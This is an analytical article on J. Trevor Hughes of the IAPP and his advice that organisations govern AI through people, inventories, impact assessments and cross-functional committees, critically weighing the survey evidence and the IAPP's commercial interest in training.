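# J. Trevor Hughes on what organisations should do to govern their AI systems

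## Who is J. Trevor Hughes, and why does he say AI rules depend on people inside companies?

J. Trevor Hughes is a Canadian-born lawyer who has led the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) since 2002. The IAPP is a not-for-profit body that trains and certifies people who work in privacy and, since 2023, in AI governance. AI governance means the people, rules and procedures by which an organisation decides which AI systems to use, checks their risks and answers for the results. Hughes's main claim about AI is that laws, ethical principles and risk frameworks change nothing until somebody inside an organisation has the job of carrying them out. So he tells companies to start with the staff and procedures they already have for handling personal data, and to do so before a law requires it.

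Hughes has given this advice in interviews, speeches, panels and a few short essays rather than in a manual. His colleagues wrote much of what the IAPP publishes on the subject, so it matters which statements are his.

### From privacy officers to AI

Hughes came to the job from a Massachusetts technology company, where he was a privacy attorney, and from the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group for online advertising firms. Bryant dates Hughes's appointment to December 2002 in *Celebrating 20 years*, an article on the IAPP's own website. The IAPP was then called the International Association of Privacy Officers and had 300 members.

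The IAPP's membership grew slowly for a decade and then very fast. A background summary from about 2018, Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, gives 10,000 members for 2012 and more than 45,000 for 2018. Membership grew by 45% in each of the last two years of that period, as companies prepared for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. By March 2025, Hughes was reporting 88,000 members in 150 countries. The IAPP website now lists "100,000+ professionals", a looser term than "members", which it used a year ago.

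Hughes says AI had always had a place at the IAPP's conferences, but around 2022 the sessions began to fill up and readers began clicking on the articles. ChatGPT then brought the subject to a wider audience. On 10 May 2023 the IAPP launched its AI Governance Center, with a newsletter, an annual conference and plans for a training course and a certificate (IAPP, 2023). Its advisory board included the chief privacy officers of Microsoft, Google and IBM, several academics and a Singaporean official. The course went on sale that October. Swift (2024) reported in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance* that 200 people in Washington sat the first three-hour exam in April 2024.

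### The measures in plain words

The work Hughes wants these people to do comes down to a few measures. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants.

- **AI inventory:** a maintained list of the AI systems the company builds, buys or uses. The ranking software goes on it, with its purpose and its owner.
- **AI impact assessment:** a documented review of whom the system could harm, how, and what the company will do about it. Here the worry might be that the software marks down older applicants, and the remedy a test for that before anyone relies on the scores.
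- **Accountability structure:** the assignment of named people who approve the software, monitor it and answer for it, with a line to senior management.
- **Cross-functional governance committee:** a standing group from legal, privacy, security, technology and business teams that reviews purchases like this one together.

Companies were already using some of these when the IAPP held its first AI governance conference in November 2023. In *Takeaways From the IAPP’s AI Governance Global Conference*, Ruehr and Castic (2023) listed committees and impact assessments among the usual parts of a company's programme, and gave the committee the further job of deciding how much risk the company will accept. Three years later, Houlihan wrote in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that each use of AI should have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support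 its approval. Houlihan works for Ireland's inward investment agency and was writing as an outside contributor to the IAPP's site. Hughes tends to speak of "structures" and leave such detail to others.

### Why rules need people

In the weeks after the centre opened, Hughes told Tech Brew (*Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*) that an AI bill of rights, risk frameworks and research centres were all essential, but that "none of it means anything if there aren’t people inside organizations" to do the work. He also told InformationWeek (*Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?*) that plenty of think tanks, advocacy groups and universities were studying AI, but nobody was "building the people to actually do the work inside organizations".

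Hughes pointed out that there was no comprehensive AI law anywhere at the time, so people inside companies would be working from ethical principles. They would look for discriminatory outcomes and check that training data was broad enough and free of built-in racism or misogyny. Companies would share what they learned about risks and work out good practice together. He worried about bias, leaked corporate secrets, copyright disputes, defamation, deepfakes, and the public's loss of confidence in the news, but was reluctant to call AI an existential threat. He focuses on what goes wrong when ordinary organisations use AI carelessly, and says very little about whether AI developers can keep control of their most powerful systems.

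He gave the fuller version on 13 March 2025 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal group of British MPs and peers. APPG AI's record is *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025). The group's secretariat calls it a "creative transcript" and says it leaves things out, so his wording there is approximate.

Hughes began with the history of cameras. Photography was decades old by the late nineteenth century, but flexible film made cameras small enough to carry and hide, so strangers could now photograph people without their consent. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, law partners in Massachusetts, responded with *The Right to Privacy*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* on 15 December 1890. (The transcript also has them considering the problem in 1892, which cannot be right.) Warren and Brandeis, who later became a Supreme Court justice,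 argued that "recent inventions and business methods" called for a next step in protecting the person, a right "to be let alone". Hughes concludes that the law has to change when technology creates harms nobody foresaw.

Once the law has changed, Hughes told the group, "we have to build the structures that give life to the law". By structures he means the professionals who turn a legal standard into an organisation's everyday practice, along with the resources and technology they work with.

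The camera story supports the claim that law follows technology well, though it also shows how slowly this happens. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on advertising posters without her consent. The state legislature passed a privacy statute only after a public outcry, in 1903, thirteen years after the article. But the story includes no company privacy staff. To support his claim that law needs people inside organisations, Hughes has to rely on what happened to his own profession under the GDPR.

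He told the parliamentarians that the research firm Gartner estimated that 10% of the world's population lived under a comprehensive privacy law in January 2020. The IAPP repeated the exercise in January 2025 and got 82%. He said the profession grew to do the work these laws created.

*The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, an IAPP essay, gives more detail on the same history. It dates from when the EU's AI Act was still in draft, and Hughes's official IAPP profile, *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*, lists it among his contributions. According to the essay, demand for privacy staff was already rising before the GDPR, but it rose sharply once regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people. There were too few of them, and companies were still catching up on compliance long after the law took effect. The essay argues that rules are "reduced to just words" without people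 to apply them, and recommends training the AI workforce before the AI laws arrive to avoid a repeat.

This history shows fairly convincingly that legal duties create jobs. It is weaker evidence that the people in those jobs make the law work, which Hughes's argument depends on. Membership figures don't measure how many misuses of data were prevented by privacy professionals, and companies may have been late in complying with the GDPR for reasons that had little to do with staffing, such as cost or unclear guidance. The essay also claims that a professional workforce puts responsible governance into practice more nimbly than regulation and enforcement can alone, but it offers no comparison to support this.

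If a law requires an impact assessment, somebody has to write it, and somebody who understands what they are assessing will write a better one. This modest version of the argument hardly needs evidence, and I doubt many people would dispute it. The disagreements are about how many such people a company needs, what they have to know, and whether anyone will listen to them.

Hughes thinks AI governance is harder to master than privacy because it also raises questions of competition, intellectual property, consumer safety and discrimination. Most organisations deal with these in separate departments, a disorder he calls "digital entropy", and a person expert in all of them would be a "unicorn". The IAPP took 25 years to grow from 300 members to 88,000, and he considers even that too few for data protection alone. AI is moving faster, so he proposes retraining people who already do related jobs,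 above all privacy staff, many of whom have already had AI added to their duties.

The IAPP's later research fits the point about unicorns. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026, Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, drew on IAPP surveys and on job descriptions collected between January and July of that year. She sorted AI governance work into eight types, including legal, technical, risk and product, and concluded that it does not belong to any single role.

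### What "policy neutral" leaves open

The IAPP calls itself policy neutral, and Hughes repeated the phrase to the parliamentary group, adding that it is not a lobbying or campaigning body. The practical reason is its membership, which Grant Thornton describes as a "big tent" of regulators, campaigning groups and advertising technology firms. The association would lose some of them if it took sides on a privacy bill. So Hughes will say that a law is influential, or that the United States is an outlier for lacking one, but he rarely tells legislators to pass a particular text, and he mostly offers no verdict on the EU's AI Act.

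The IAPP's neutrality has a large exception. The same summary says that the IAPP takes no policy position beyond its mission to define, support and improve the profession. The essay on professionalising AI governance uses that exception to call for internationally recognised credentials and "regulatory recognition", meaning that governments should require organisations to have qualified people responsible for AI. That is a policy position, though it is compatible with almost any AI law.

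Hughes called for innovation in policy, but his speech, as printed in the parliamentary document, does not advise organisations to influence legislators. The list of "proposed actions" printed after the speech can mislead readers on this point, because it includes taking part in policy discussions to shape regulation. That list is the secretariat's summary.

### What the IAPP sells

Hughes concludes by recommending training and certifying people, services the IAPP sells. He has been open about the connection. In a profile from about 2022, Business NH Magazine's *After 25 Years, IAPP Leader Sees Demand Skyrocketing*, he said a national US privacy law would mean significant growth for the IAPP.

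ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, which reproduces the association's tax filings, shows that the IAPP had revenue of $71.3 million in 2024. About 89% came from "program services", the tax category for what a non-profit earns from its own activities, and none came from donations. Hughes was paid $1.17 million that year, up from $894,000 in 2023. The IAPP has awarded 100,000 certificates across all its subjects. *AI governance professionals*, by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, reports that it has sold its 10,000th AI governance course.

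The filings also give some idea of how much a new law can increase the association's income. In 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, its program income rose by 49%, from $27.6 million to $41.3 million. In 2024, the first full year the AI course was on sale, it rose by about 7.5%. The filings don't report AI income separately, but by the end of 2024 AI had not produced an increase close to the one in 2018.

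This interest is a reason to examine his estimates of demand closely, and some of them are weakly supported. In the IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals*, published in October 2023, Hughes described a "workforce gap": 60% of organisations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year, but only 20% had a designated professional. The 60% includes organisations that had not yet started, so it is unsurprising that those had nobody in post. According to the IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, 33% of respondents to a survey published earlier that year by the IAPP and the consulting firm FTI named a lack of training and certification as a key challenge. That is a sizeable minority, but the IAPP sells both training and certification. Hughes has also said that 1.5 to 2.5 million privacy professionals will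 be needed within five to ten years, and tens or even hundreds of thousands of people for AI governance, without showing how he arrived at either number.

The IAPP's income from training doesn't make Hughes wrong, and organisations with no stake in that income have paid for the training. The October 2023 announcement listed 45 of them, including Pfizer, Cisco and Walgreens, which together promised to train more than 1,000 employees. That is an average of about two dozen each, an inexpensive trial for companies of that size.

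Given the commercial interest, readers should separate two claims that the essay combines. The first is that AI rules need competent people inside organisations, and the second is that those people need a recognised credential. The essay cites a US executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, a proposed Canadian code for generative AI and the drafts of the EU's AI Act as precedents for official recognition. It describes these as calling for responsible officials, designated staff, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention any of them calling for a certificate.

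## What does he say companies should build on, and how do inventories and assessments work?

Hughes tells companies to start with the staff and procedures of their privacy programme. His reasons, which he gave Tech Brew in May 2023, were that privacy staff have "massively transferable skills" and that companies were already using the structures of their privacy departments to manage AI risk.

Troester-Falk describes the skills more fully in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*. Privacy staff already assess risks, question suppliers, document decisions and refer difficult cases to senior people. To vet a payroll supplier, for example, they ask what data it receives, work out whom a leak would hurt, write down the answers and get a manager to sign them off. Vetting an AI supplier takes the same steps, but the questions are harder.

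### The surveys behind the claim

Hughes backs the second reason with surveys. The main one available in 2023 was the *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), a joint study by the IAPP and FTI. It drew on interviews with people at organisations in six industries, including banking, retail and technology, and on workshops and survey sessions with 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022. According to the IAPP's later summary, more than 50% of respondents designing AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

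According to CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, 70% of respondents were about to start AI governance or were still putting it in place, and 10% had no plans for it. Only 30% had a central inventory of their models, and only 30% had a formal process for deciding when an AI system needed an assessment.

The sample favours Hughes's conclusion. People who attend a privacy association's retreat tend to work at companies with established privacy departments, and they hear about the AI projects that pass through those departments. The retreat took place four months before ChatGPT came out. The figures show what companies were doing, which may have little to do with what works, because a company may build on its privacy programme simply because it has one. The study does report that organisations with clearer AI governance work closely with their privacy staff. But a bank with plenty of money and a strict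 regulator will probably have good privacy and good AI governance whether or not one supports the other.

In 2025 Hughes gave the parliamentary group newer figures. According to APPG AI's record, he said that the file labelled "AI risk" goes to the privacy leader in over 50% of organisations, and that over 80% of the members who answered a survey had taken on work outside privacy in the past two years. The transcript describes this extra work as "AI issues". But the 80% figure probably comes from the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024 Infographic* (2024), where 81% is the share of privacy professionals with any additional responsibility, including cybersecurity compliance and data ethics. The share with AI governance duties appears to be 55%.

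Privacy staff usually help with AI governance but much less often run it. The IAPP found in 2023 that 57% of privacy functions had acquired AI governance duties, and Troester-Falk cites a more recent IAPP figure of 68% for individual privacy professionals. But in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, privacy had primary responsibility for AI governance in only 22% of cases, level with legal and compliance and a little ahead of IT at 17%. Hughes's picture of the file landing on the privacy leader's desk suggests a bigger role than these figures do.

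There is very little evidence about results. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) says that companies tend to give the work to existing staff first and then hire and empower senior managers, and it links this sequence to fewer problems in using AI. That gives some support to starting with existing staff, provided the company goes on to hire and empower senior managers.

### What privacy staff have to learn

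Hughes acknowledged to Tech Brew that AI raises issues outside the traditional work of privacy staff, including algorithmic bias, fairness, testing for discriminatory outcomes, content moderation and intellectual property. These gaps in their experience are serious when a system makes decisions about people. They also weaken the advice he gave in InformationWeek to check training data for prejudice, because a privacy officer who knows nothing about bias can't do much with the data.

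Troester-Falk thinks privacy staff are better prepared on fairness than this implies. They were reviewing "disparate impact", where a rule or system harms one group more than another, years before anyone called it AI governance. She worries more about their technical knowledge. Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her data after a supplier has trained a model on it. Erasing her record from the database leaves the model unchanged, and removing her data's influence may mean retraining it. A privacy officer has to know to ask about this, even without knowing how to do it.

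She would also give some of the work to other teams. Privacy staff can require a bias test, but data scientists should choose the method and run it, and security staff should attack the system to look for weaknesses. In her experience, privacy departments often take on such jobs because nobody else has claimed them.

### From privacy records to an AI inventory

The GDPR already requires most sizeable organisations to keep a record of processing activities, which lists the personal data they use, why they use it and who receives it. Janine McKelvey, a lawyer at the telecoms company BT, told the same parliamentary meeting that BT was building on this record to make an inventory of where it builds, develops and uses AI. BT had also added questions about human rights and ethics to its privacy impact assessment. This is the clearest example of Hughes's advice in use, although McKelvey gave no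 results.

Hughes does not appear to have mentioned AI inventories by name in any interview or speech, so the detail here comes from IAPP material and practitioners. The IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024 Infographic* (2024) lists inventories and risk assessments among its practical approaches.

A record of processing covers only personal data, so it will miss an AI system that uses none, such as one that forecasts how much cash an ATM will need. AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* suggests starting instead from the register of IT assets that many organisations already keep. That register would include the forecasting system, though perhaps not a chatbot that staff use through a website, so a company would do well to check both lists.

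Panellists at the IAPP's 2026 summit suggested that companies pick one AI system already in use and ask six things about it. *AI Governance* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists them: who owns the system, what its risk tier is, when it was last assessed, what events would change that assessment, which rules apply, and whether it depends on a vendor.

### An invented example: the loan-ranking tool

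Imagine that a bank in the European Union buys a tool that ranks applications for personal loans by how likely each applicant is to repay. Loan officers see the ranking when they make their decisions. The bank's inventory entry might look like this:

| Question | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of consumer lending, who can approve, escalate or stop its use |
| Risk tier | High, because it affects who gets credit |
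| Last assessment | 12 October 2026, before purchase |
| Triggers for reassessment | New model version, new data source, different cut-off score, use for another product, evidence of discrimination |
| Rules | GDPR, EU AI Act, consumer credit and equality law, the bank's lending policy |
| Vendor dependencies | Vendor trains and hosts the model, must announce material changes, and needs permission to train on the bank's customer data |

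The triggers matter because an AI system's behaviour and data can change while its name and screens stay the same, as one of the summit panels warned. The October assessment may then no longer describe the tool the bank uses. The bank will often learn of a new version only if the contract requires the vendor to announce it. Panellists therefore wanted contracts to cover notice of changes, limits on training, prohibited uses and the right to audit.

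The bank then carries out a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires it to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures that will address them. The bank records that the tool reads each applicant's income, debts and five years of repayments, and asks whether two years would be enough. It considers what happens if the data leaks, if a record is wrong, or if nobody can explain a refusal. Its measures include encryption, a date for deleting the data, a way for applicants to correct mistakes, and a loan officer with the authority to overrule the ranking.

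A careful assessor could also consider discrimination, because "rights and freedoms" covers more than privacy, and this counts in favour of Hughes's approach. But the assessment starts from the data, and a bank can handle data lawfully and securely while its tool ranks people badly.

The AI impact assessment has to examine the ranking itself. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, found that companies usually start an assessment, gather information about the system, weigh its risks and benefits, and then choose and test safeguards, though not always in that order. The bank starts its assessment when it buys the tool, then asks the vendor whose loans the model learned from. If the borrowers were mostly salaried people in another country, the tool may misjudge self-employed applicants at home. The bank also considers other uses staff may later find for the tool, such as setting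 interest rates.

Suppose the bank then tests the tool on the original applications of 2,000 past borrowers who repaid in full, half of them under 30 and half older. The tool puts 300 of the younger borrowers below the cut-off and 150 of the older ones, so younger people who would have repaid are twice as likely to get a low ranking (30% against 15%). The data protection assessment described above would not have found this. The test doesn't cover people the bank turned down, because they never had the chance to repay.

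The bank might respond by asking the vendor to remove an input that penalises young people, such as the length of their credit history, or by having a second officer review low rankings. It then repeats the test. It should also check how often loan officers overrule the tool, because an officer who always follows the ranking does not provide a safeguard. The bank compares the remaining risk, called "residual risk", with its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it has decided to accept. Then it records its decision and updates the inventory.

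Some of the companies Berrick consulted add AI questions to their existing risk questionnaires and remove duplicates, so that a project team answers each question only once. The bank could reuse the descriptions of the data, purpose, vendor and some safeguards from its privacy assessment, but it would still have to design and run the bias test from scratch.

### Where assessments fail

Berrick works for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that consulted more than 60 companies in 2024 through a workshop, meetings and interviews. The companies spoke anonymously, which probably made them more candid. The study mostly reports that "many" or "some" companies do something, without counting them. Many participants were members of the Forum, so they presumably take more interest in governance than the average company. The difficulties they reported are likely to be at least as common at other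 companies.

Many companies had trouble getting information from vendors. A vendor may treat its training data as a trade secret, or may have bought the model from a developer who told it little. Sometimes the company's contact is a salesperson who doesn't know the answer. The bank's question about whose loans the model learned from could easily go unanswered. Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding someone at the vendor with technical knowledge or, where appropriate, considering another product.

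Companies also struggled to foresee what could go wrong. A common formula for risk multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, but nobody can estimate the likelihood well when the users and conditions keep changing. In the bank's case, a recession might change which applicants repay. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which have more possible uses than any assessor could list.

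Even when companies knew the risk, they often couldn't tell whether they had reduced it enough. There is no single measure of bias. The bank compared how often the tool marked down good borrowers in each age group. It could instead have compared the overall share of each group above the cut-off, and a tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Test results may also not hold after launch. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in testing, under conditions that differ from real use.

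Berrick reports that when risk managers call a use of AI very risky, their leaders may tell them to concentrate on managing the risk instead. A better form won't fix this problem. An assessment is of little use if nobody can act on a bad result, which is why Hughes also cares about who answers for AI inside a company.

The study gives mixed support to Hughes's starting point. Privacy staff have years of practice at questioning vendors and will probably do that as well as anyone. But choosing a measure of fairness requires knowledge of statistics and lending, which people don't get from working with privacy law. Berrick also found that chief privacy officers and their teams are not usually set up to take on AI governance alone.

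### Whether AI needs its own function

Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer and former IAPP executive, has suggested that the AI and privacy fields perhaps shouldn't mingle as much as Hughes wants. Kris Klein, who leads the IAPP in Canada and is a friend of Tene's, recalled the suggestion in an IAPP column (2025). Klein thought Tene was partly playing devil's advocate, and replied that the two fields had undoubtedly become intertwined by 2025. That is true, but it doesn't show that they should have, and Klein doesn't report Tene's reasons.

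The law firm CMS concludes that privacy staff can play a valuable part in governing AI, but adds some reasons for caution. Privacy staff already have a heavy workload, they may lack specialised knowledge of AI, and the two jobs can conflict. Privacy law requires a company to collect as little data as it can, while a trustworthy AI system may need a lot. To test its tool for ethnic bias, for example, the bank would need data on ethnicity, which a privacy officer would normally tell it not to collect.

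Hughes could reasonably reply that the bank has to settle the conflict whoever does the assessment, and that two separate departments might each complete their own review without noticing it. He answers the point about knowledge with training. The workload is harder for him to answer, because he already considers the privacy profession too small for its own work and is proposing to give many of the same people a second job. He also wants to retrain others, including people in cybersecurity and content moderation, but they are presumably busy too.

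In *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*, Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola object to a different part of the plan. They acknowledge that many organisations still manage AI risk through departments such as privacy and security, but argue that a company needs a central AI governance function with its own staff once its adoption of AI passes a certain level. They argue that the need is greater when the company uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Sethaphanich is an AI governance lawyer at McDonald's, and SchianodiCola is an adviser at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

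Hughes could accept most of this. His advice is about where to start, and he has no reason to oppose a department of specialists certified by his own association. But agents make that starting point look less adequate. If the bank replaced its ranking tool with an agent that collected documents, questioned applicants and sent out refusals, it would need to assess each of those actions and how they combine. A company could use its inventory to judge when the privacy department is no longer enough. If reassessments fall due faster than the privacy staff can complete them, the company needs people who work only on them.

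## Who should answer for AI inside a company, and why does he want departments to work together?

In his March 2025 speech to the parliamentary group, Hughes argued that companies have an organisational problem as well as a shortage of trained people. According to APPG AI's record, AI is "not in a neat and tidy box as a policy issue", and the departments that each handle part of it have no common structure.

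Suppose a supermarket chain adds a shopping assistant to its app that suggests recipes and offers personal discounts. The privacy officer worries that the assistant could infer a customer's pregnancy from her purchases. A competition lawyer asks whether the vendor also sets discounts for rival chains, because prices might then move together. The recipes may come from somebody's cookbook. Food safety staff worry about customers with nut allergies, and an equality lawyer wants to know whether poorer neighbourhoods get worse discounts. If these people work separately, one can undo another's work. For example, the privacy officer might delete allergy records as sensitive data when food safety staff need them to keep nuts out of those customers' recipes.

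A privacy and AI leader in London told Hughes he felt as if he were in an operating theatre with a surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthetist who all wanted the best for the patient, but who spoke different languages and weren't allowed to talk to each other. This describes the supermarket's trouble with the allergy records well. But letting departments talk to each other would solve only part of the problem, because somebody also has to decide whether to go ahead.

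### Digital entropy and its remedy

Hughes and his colleagues heard similar stories in Brussels, Ottawa, Singapore and elsewhere, and settled on the name "digital entropy". In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder, and under the second law of thermodynamics it tends to increase. Hughes told the group that this is "not an immutable law", because new energy can restore order. Physicists would disagree that the law isn't immutable, since it has no known exceptions. But it applies to systems cut off from their surroundings, and a freezer can use electricity from outside to turn water into more orderly ice.

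Hughes wants new policy and retrained professionals. None of these professionals will be expert in every subject, so retraining can only work if they then share what they know.

Retraining is the easier half of this remedy to defend. The IAPP (2024) attributes the disorder partly to the growing number of digital laws, so another law could make it worse. But Isabelle Roccia, who runs the IAPP's European work, told the same meeting that a pause in lawmaking in Brussels would not necessarily bring legal certainty, because companies would still face tensions between existing laws. Janine McKelvey of BT had a more practical answer to the laws BT faces in 180 countries. She looks for the principles they share, tries to cover at least 80% of those, and then works out what else BT's products need.

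### How many companies have joined up their departments

For the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024* (2024), researchers interviewed more than 20 senior decision-makers at technologically advanced organisations and added answers from the association's annual survey of more than 670 people. They sorted organisations into three levels of maturity, which Kanthasamy (2025), in *The increasing need to address digital governance*, sets out. Applied to the supermarket, they would look roughly like this:

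- **Analog:** each department reviews the shopping assistant by itself, with its own form and no common approach.
- **Augmented:** the departments stay separate but follow an agreed approach, with joint meetings and shared reviews.
- **Aligned:** the company has merged these arrangements into a single process for all its digital risks.

Hughes told the parliamentarians that very few organisations would put themselves at the highest level. For the newer *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) asked the IAPP's members 74 questions between April and June 2025, and more than 600 people in 45 countries answered. According to the IAPP's summary of the report (2025), 35% of organisations were analog, 48% augmented and 17% aligned.

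Calling this scale "maturity" implies that a company with one process governs AI better than a company with five. Quinn's *Complex Tech Rules Fuel 'Digital Entropy' for Businesses* lists the benefits the IAPP expects from clearer models, including better coordination and more visible decisions. These are plausible, but a company with a single well-organised process could still approve bad systems. Kanthasamy, who works for the IAPP, thinks the right level usually depends on the type of organisation, what its leaders want and what its competitors are doing. He doesn't claim that every organisation should hurry to the top level.

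Hughes has since put the point more strongly. According to the programme for his talk in Sydney on 3 December 2025, the IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2025), he would call on professionals to "recognize the end of the era of siloes", meaning departments that work in isolation. LaLonde (2026), in *Digital governance in 2026*, went further, writing that the silos "have effectively collapsed". That is hard to reconcile with the survey LaLonde had worked on the year before, in which about a third of organisations were still analog. The IAPP (2026) also advertised a Global Summit session on the premise that privacy, security, AI governance and procurement teams typically work separately and duplicate each other's work. Hughes's theme makes more sense as advice than as a description of most companies.

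### An owner and a committee

Hughes has said less about what should replace the separate departments. When the 2024 report came out, he said that organisations "must prioritize appointing leadership to steer their response". In May 2025 he moderated *Responding to Digital Responsibility*, a panel at the European data protection conference CPDP, where the programme listed managing risk across departments as a question for the speakers. The parliamentary document recommends "collaborative frameworks", but that recommendation appears in the secretariat's list of actions, and his speech contains nothing so specific. He doesn't appear to have prescribed a committee anywhere, so the details have to come from other people.

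Castic and Ruehr found that committees at many companies also review individual uses of AI or write the company's policies. A committee that reviews uses needs an accountability structure, because a group can advise on the shopping assistant but can't easily run it.

In the supermarket, the head of online sales might propose the assistant and become its owner. At the committee's meeting, the privacy and food safety staff find they disagree about the allergy records. They agree to keep the records of customers who consent, and to use them only for safety. The committee's chair, perhaps the general counsel, can refuse the assistant. The owner shouldn't have the final say, because she has sales targets to meet. If she objects, the chief executive decides and puts the reasons in writing.

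After the launch, the owner follows complaints and test results, and she can switch the assistant off without waiting for the next meeting. Houlihan thinks oversight of AI agents has to include both the authority and the ability to stop an action. He also wants someone to be responsible for the decision to reassess a supplier's service when its capabilities change, and suggests exercises to test whether staff know how to escalate an unexpected result.

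The board needs much less detail. Houlihan would show it the company's material exposures and evidence that managers can detect and contain failures. The supermarket's board might see a short list of high-risk systems, any injuries to customers, and any refusal that the chief executive overturned. Some boards may struggle to use even that. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies found that boards were still developing the skills and information flows they need to govern AI.

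### Mastercard, IBM and BT

Mastercard's arrangement is fairly similar to the supermarket's. A case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the IAPP produced with Credo AI, describes a core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. The team screens AI projects from every department and calls in specialists, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when needed. Projects that may be high-risk go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The council and the core team advise departments on how to reduce the risk. It is unclear from the case study whether they can also refuse a project.

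Caroline Louveaux, Mastercard's chief privacy and data responsibility officer, spoke about a committee like this at the association's 2024 privacy summit. She said Mastercard reviews all its products with one process and one tool (IAPP, 2024). Its privacy and data strategy teams had worked together for almost five years, beginning with the GDPR, before the company combined them in a single AI governance programme in 2022.

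IBM's AI Ethics Board, whose members come from several disciplines, governs the company's AI ethics policies and practices. A core team in the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology handles the daily work, and compliance specialists inside the business units help assess new systems. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the same summit that a company needs to understand how its HR and finance teams each use AI. A central committee is unlikely to know this unless someone from those teams tells it.

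BT has put data, AI and security under one general counsel, McKelvey, who called her title quite new in the UK. She told the parliamentary group that BT created the department because it "couldn't just look at personal data" and think it had solved the problem. She probably has more compliance and assurance staff than lawyers, as well as people from risk, security and technology. This leaves fewer departments to coordinate, though her lawyers still have to turn legal duties into instructions that engineers can use.

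In these accounts, large companies describe their own arrangements. The accounts show that the structure is workable for a company that can afford specialists, but none shows that a committee or a general counsel prevented any harm.

### What the surveys show

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is based on responses from more than 670 people in 45 countries. It found that 39% of organisations had an AI governance committee, rising to 49% among those already working on AI governance. The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel in 23% of cases, the chief executive in 17% and the chief information officer in 14%.

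The answers date from spring 2024 and come from the same annual survey that the IAPP used for its 2024 report on digital governance, so neither report is independent evidence for the other. LaLonde invited people to take a new survey in 2026, but the IAPP appears not to have published a 2026 edition of the profession report.

The report claims that an effective committee reduces difficulties with AI governance, and some of its figures support this. Committees were significantly less common among respondents who complained that AI governance lacked a clear mandate or that the board didn't understand it. They were not significantly less common among those who were short of money or qualified staff, or had no tangible way to measure AI governance. Even where the figures support the claim, the causation may be reversed, since a board that already understands AI is more likely to set up a committee.

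Some survey results are awkward for Hughes. Asked what made AI governance difficult to deliver, only 15% of respondents chose an AI governance team cut off from other teams, and 24% chose a lack of structured communication, while 49% said that people didn't understand AI and its underlying technologies. Only 13% chose a lack of professional training or certification, although 31% reported a shortage of qualified AI professionals. On this evidence, separate departments are a real problem, but for many respondents a poor understanding of AI seems to have been a more basic one.

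The report also claims more than its data support about who should lead. It favours privacy or ethics and compliance teams over IT, because 67% of respondents with privacy in charge were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, against 36% with IT in charge. But confidence is a poor measure of compliance. The organisations that put IT in charge were also less likely to use AI, so some of them may have given the Act less thought.

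### When everybody is responsible

A committee can make it harder to find anyone who will answer for a decision. If twelve people approve the shopping assistant and it makes a customer ill, each of them can point out that the other eleven agreed.

Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reported on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, which sells security research, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Between 15% and 19% said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance, at large and small companies alike. Hinton doesn't report how many of those companies had a committee, so the survey can't show whether committees cause this lack of accountability.

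The other companies differ on which executive should be responsible. Below $1 billion in revenue, it was most often the security chief (26%), and between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%). At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI was most common (22%), followed by the chief information officer (18%), but only 73 people answered for companies of that size, so the gap is about three people. Of the largest companies, 21% had a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI fully in place, compared with 9% of the rest.

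The best answer to the objection is to have the committee review a system and one named person answer for it. Hughes's call to appoint leaders is compatible with this, though he hasn't spelled it out. At GE HealthCare, Lara Liss, the chief privacy and data trust officer, runs the responsible AI programme together with the chief AI officer, much as two executives chair Mastercard's council. Joint leadership gives both sides a voice, but a company that uses it should settle in advance who decides when the two leaders disagree.

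Committees can also be slow. Randstad, a recruitment company, has a steering committee for its main decisions about AI and a separate advisory board for ethical questions. It told the IAPP that this separation lets each body concentrate on its own task and decide quickly. A working group handles daily business so that the steering committee doesn't have to.

### Companies too small for a committee

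Expertise is expensive for small companies, and they might avoid compliance or fail to adopt responsible practices, according to APPG AI's summary of the discussion after Hughes's speech. The IAPP's survey suggests that many haven't started working on AI governance. Organisations with revenue below $100 million made up 20% of respondents but 39% of those not working on it.

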